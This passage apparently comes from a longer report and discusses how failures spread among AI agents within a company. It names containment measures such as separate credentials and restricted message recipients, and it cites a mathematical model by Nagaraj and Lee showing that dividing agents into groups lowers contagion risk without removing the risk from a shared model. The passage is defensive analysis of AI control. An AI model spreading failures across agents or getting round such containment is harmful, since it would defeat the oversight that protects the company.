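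The remedy depends on how the failure spreads. Giving agents separate credentials and limiting who receives their messages can keep a failure within one part of a company. Nagaraj and Lee show with a mathematical model that dividing agents into separate groups makes contagion less likely but doesn't remove the risk from a shared AI model.
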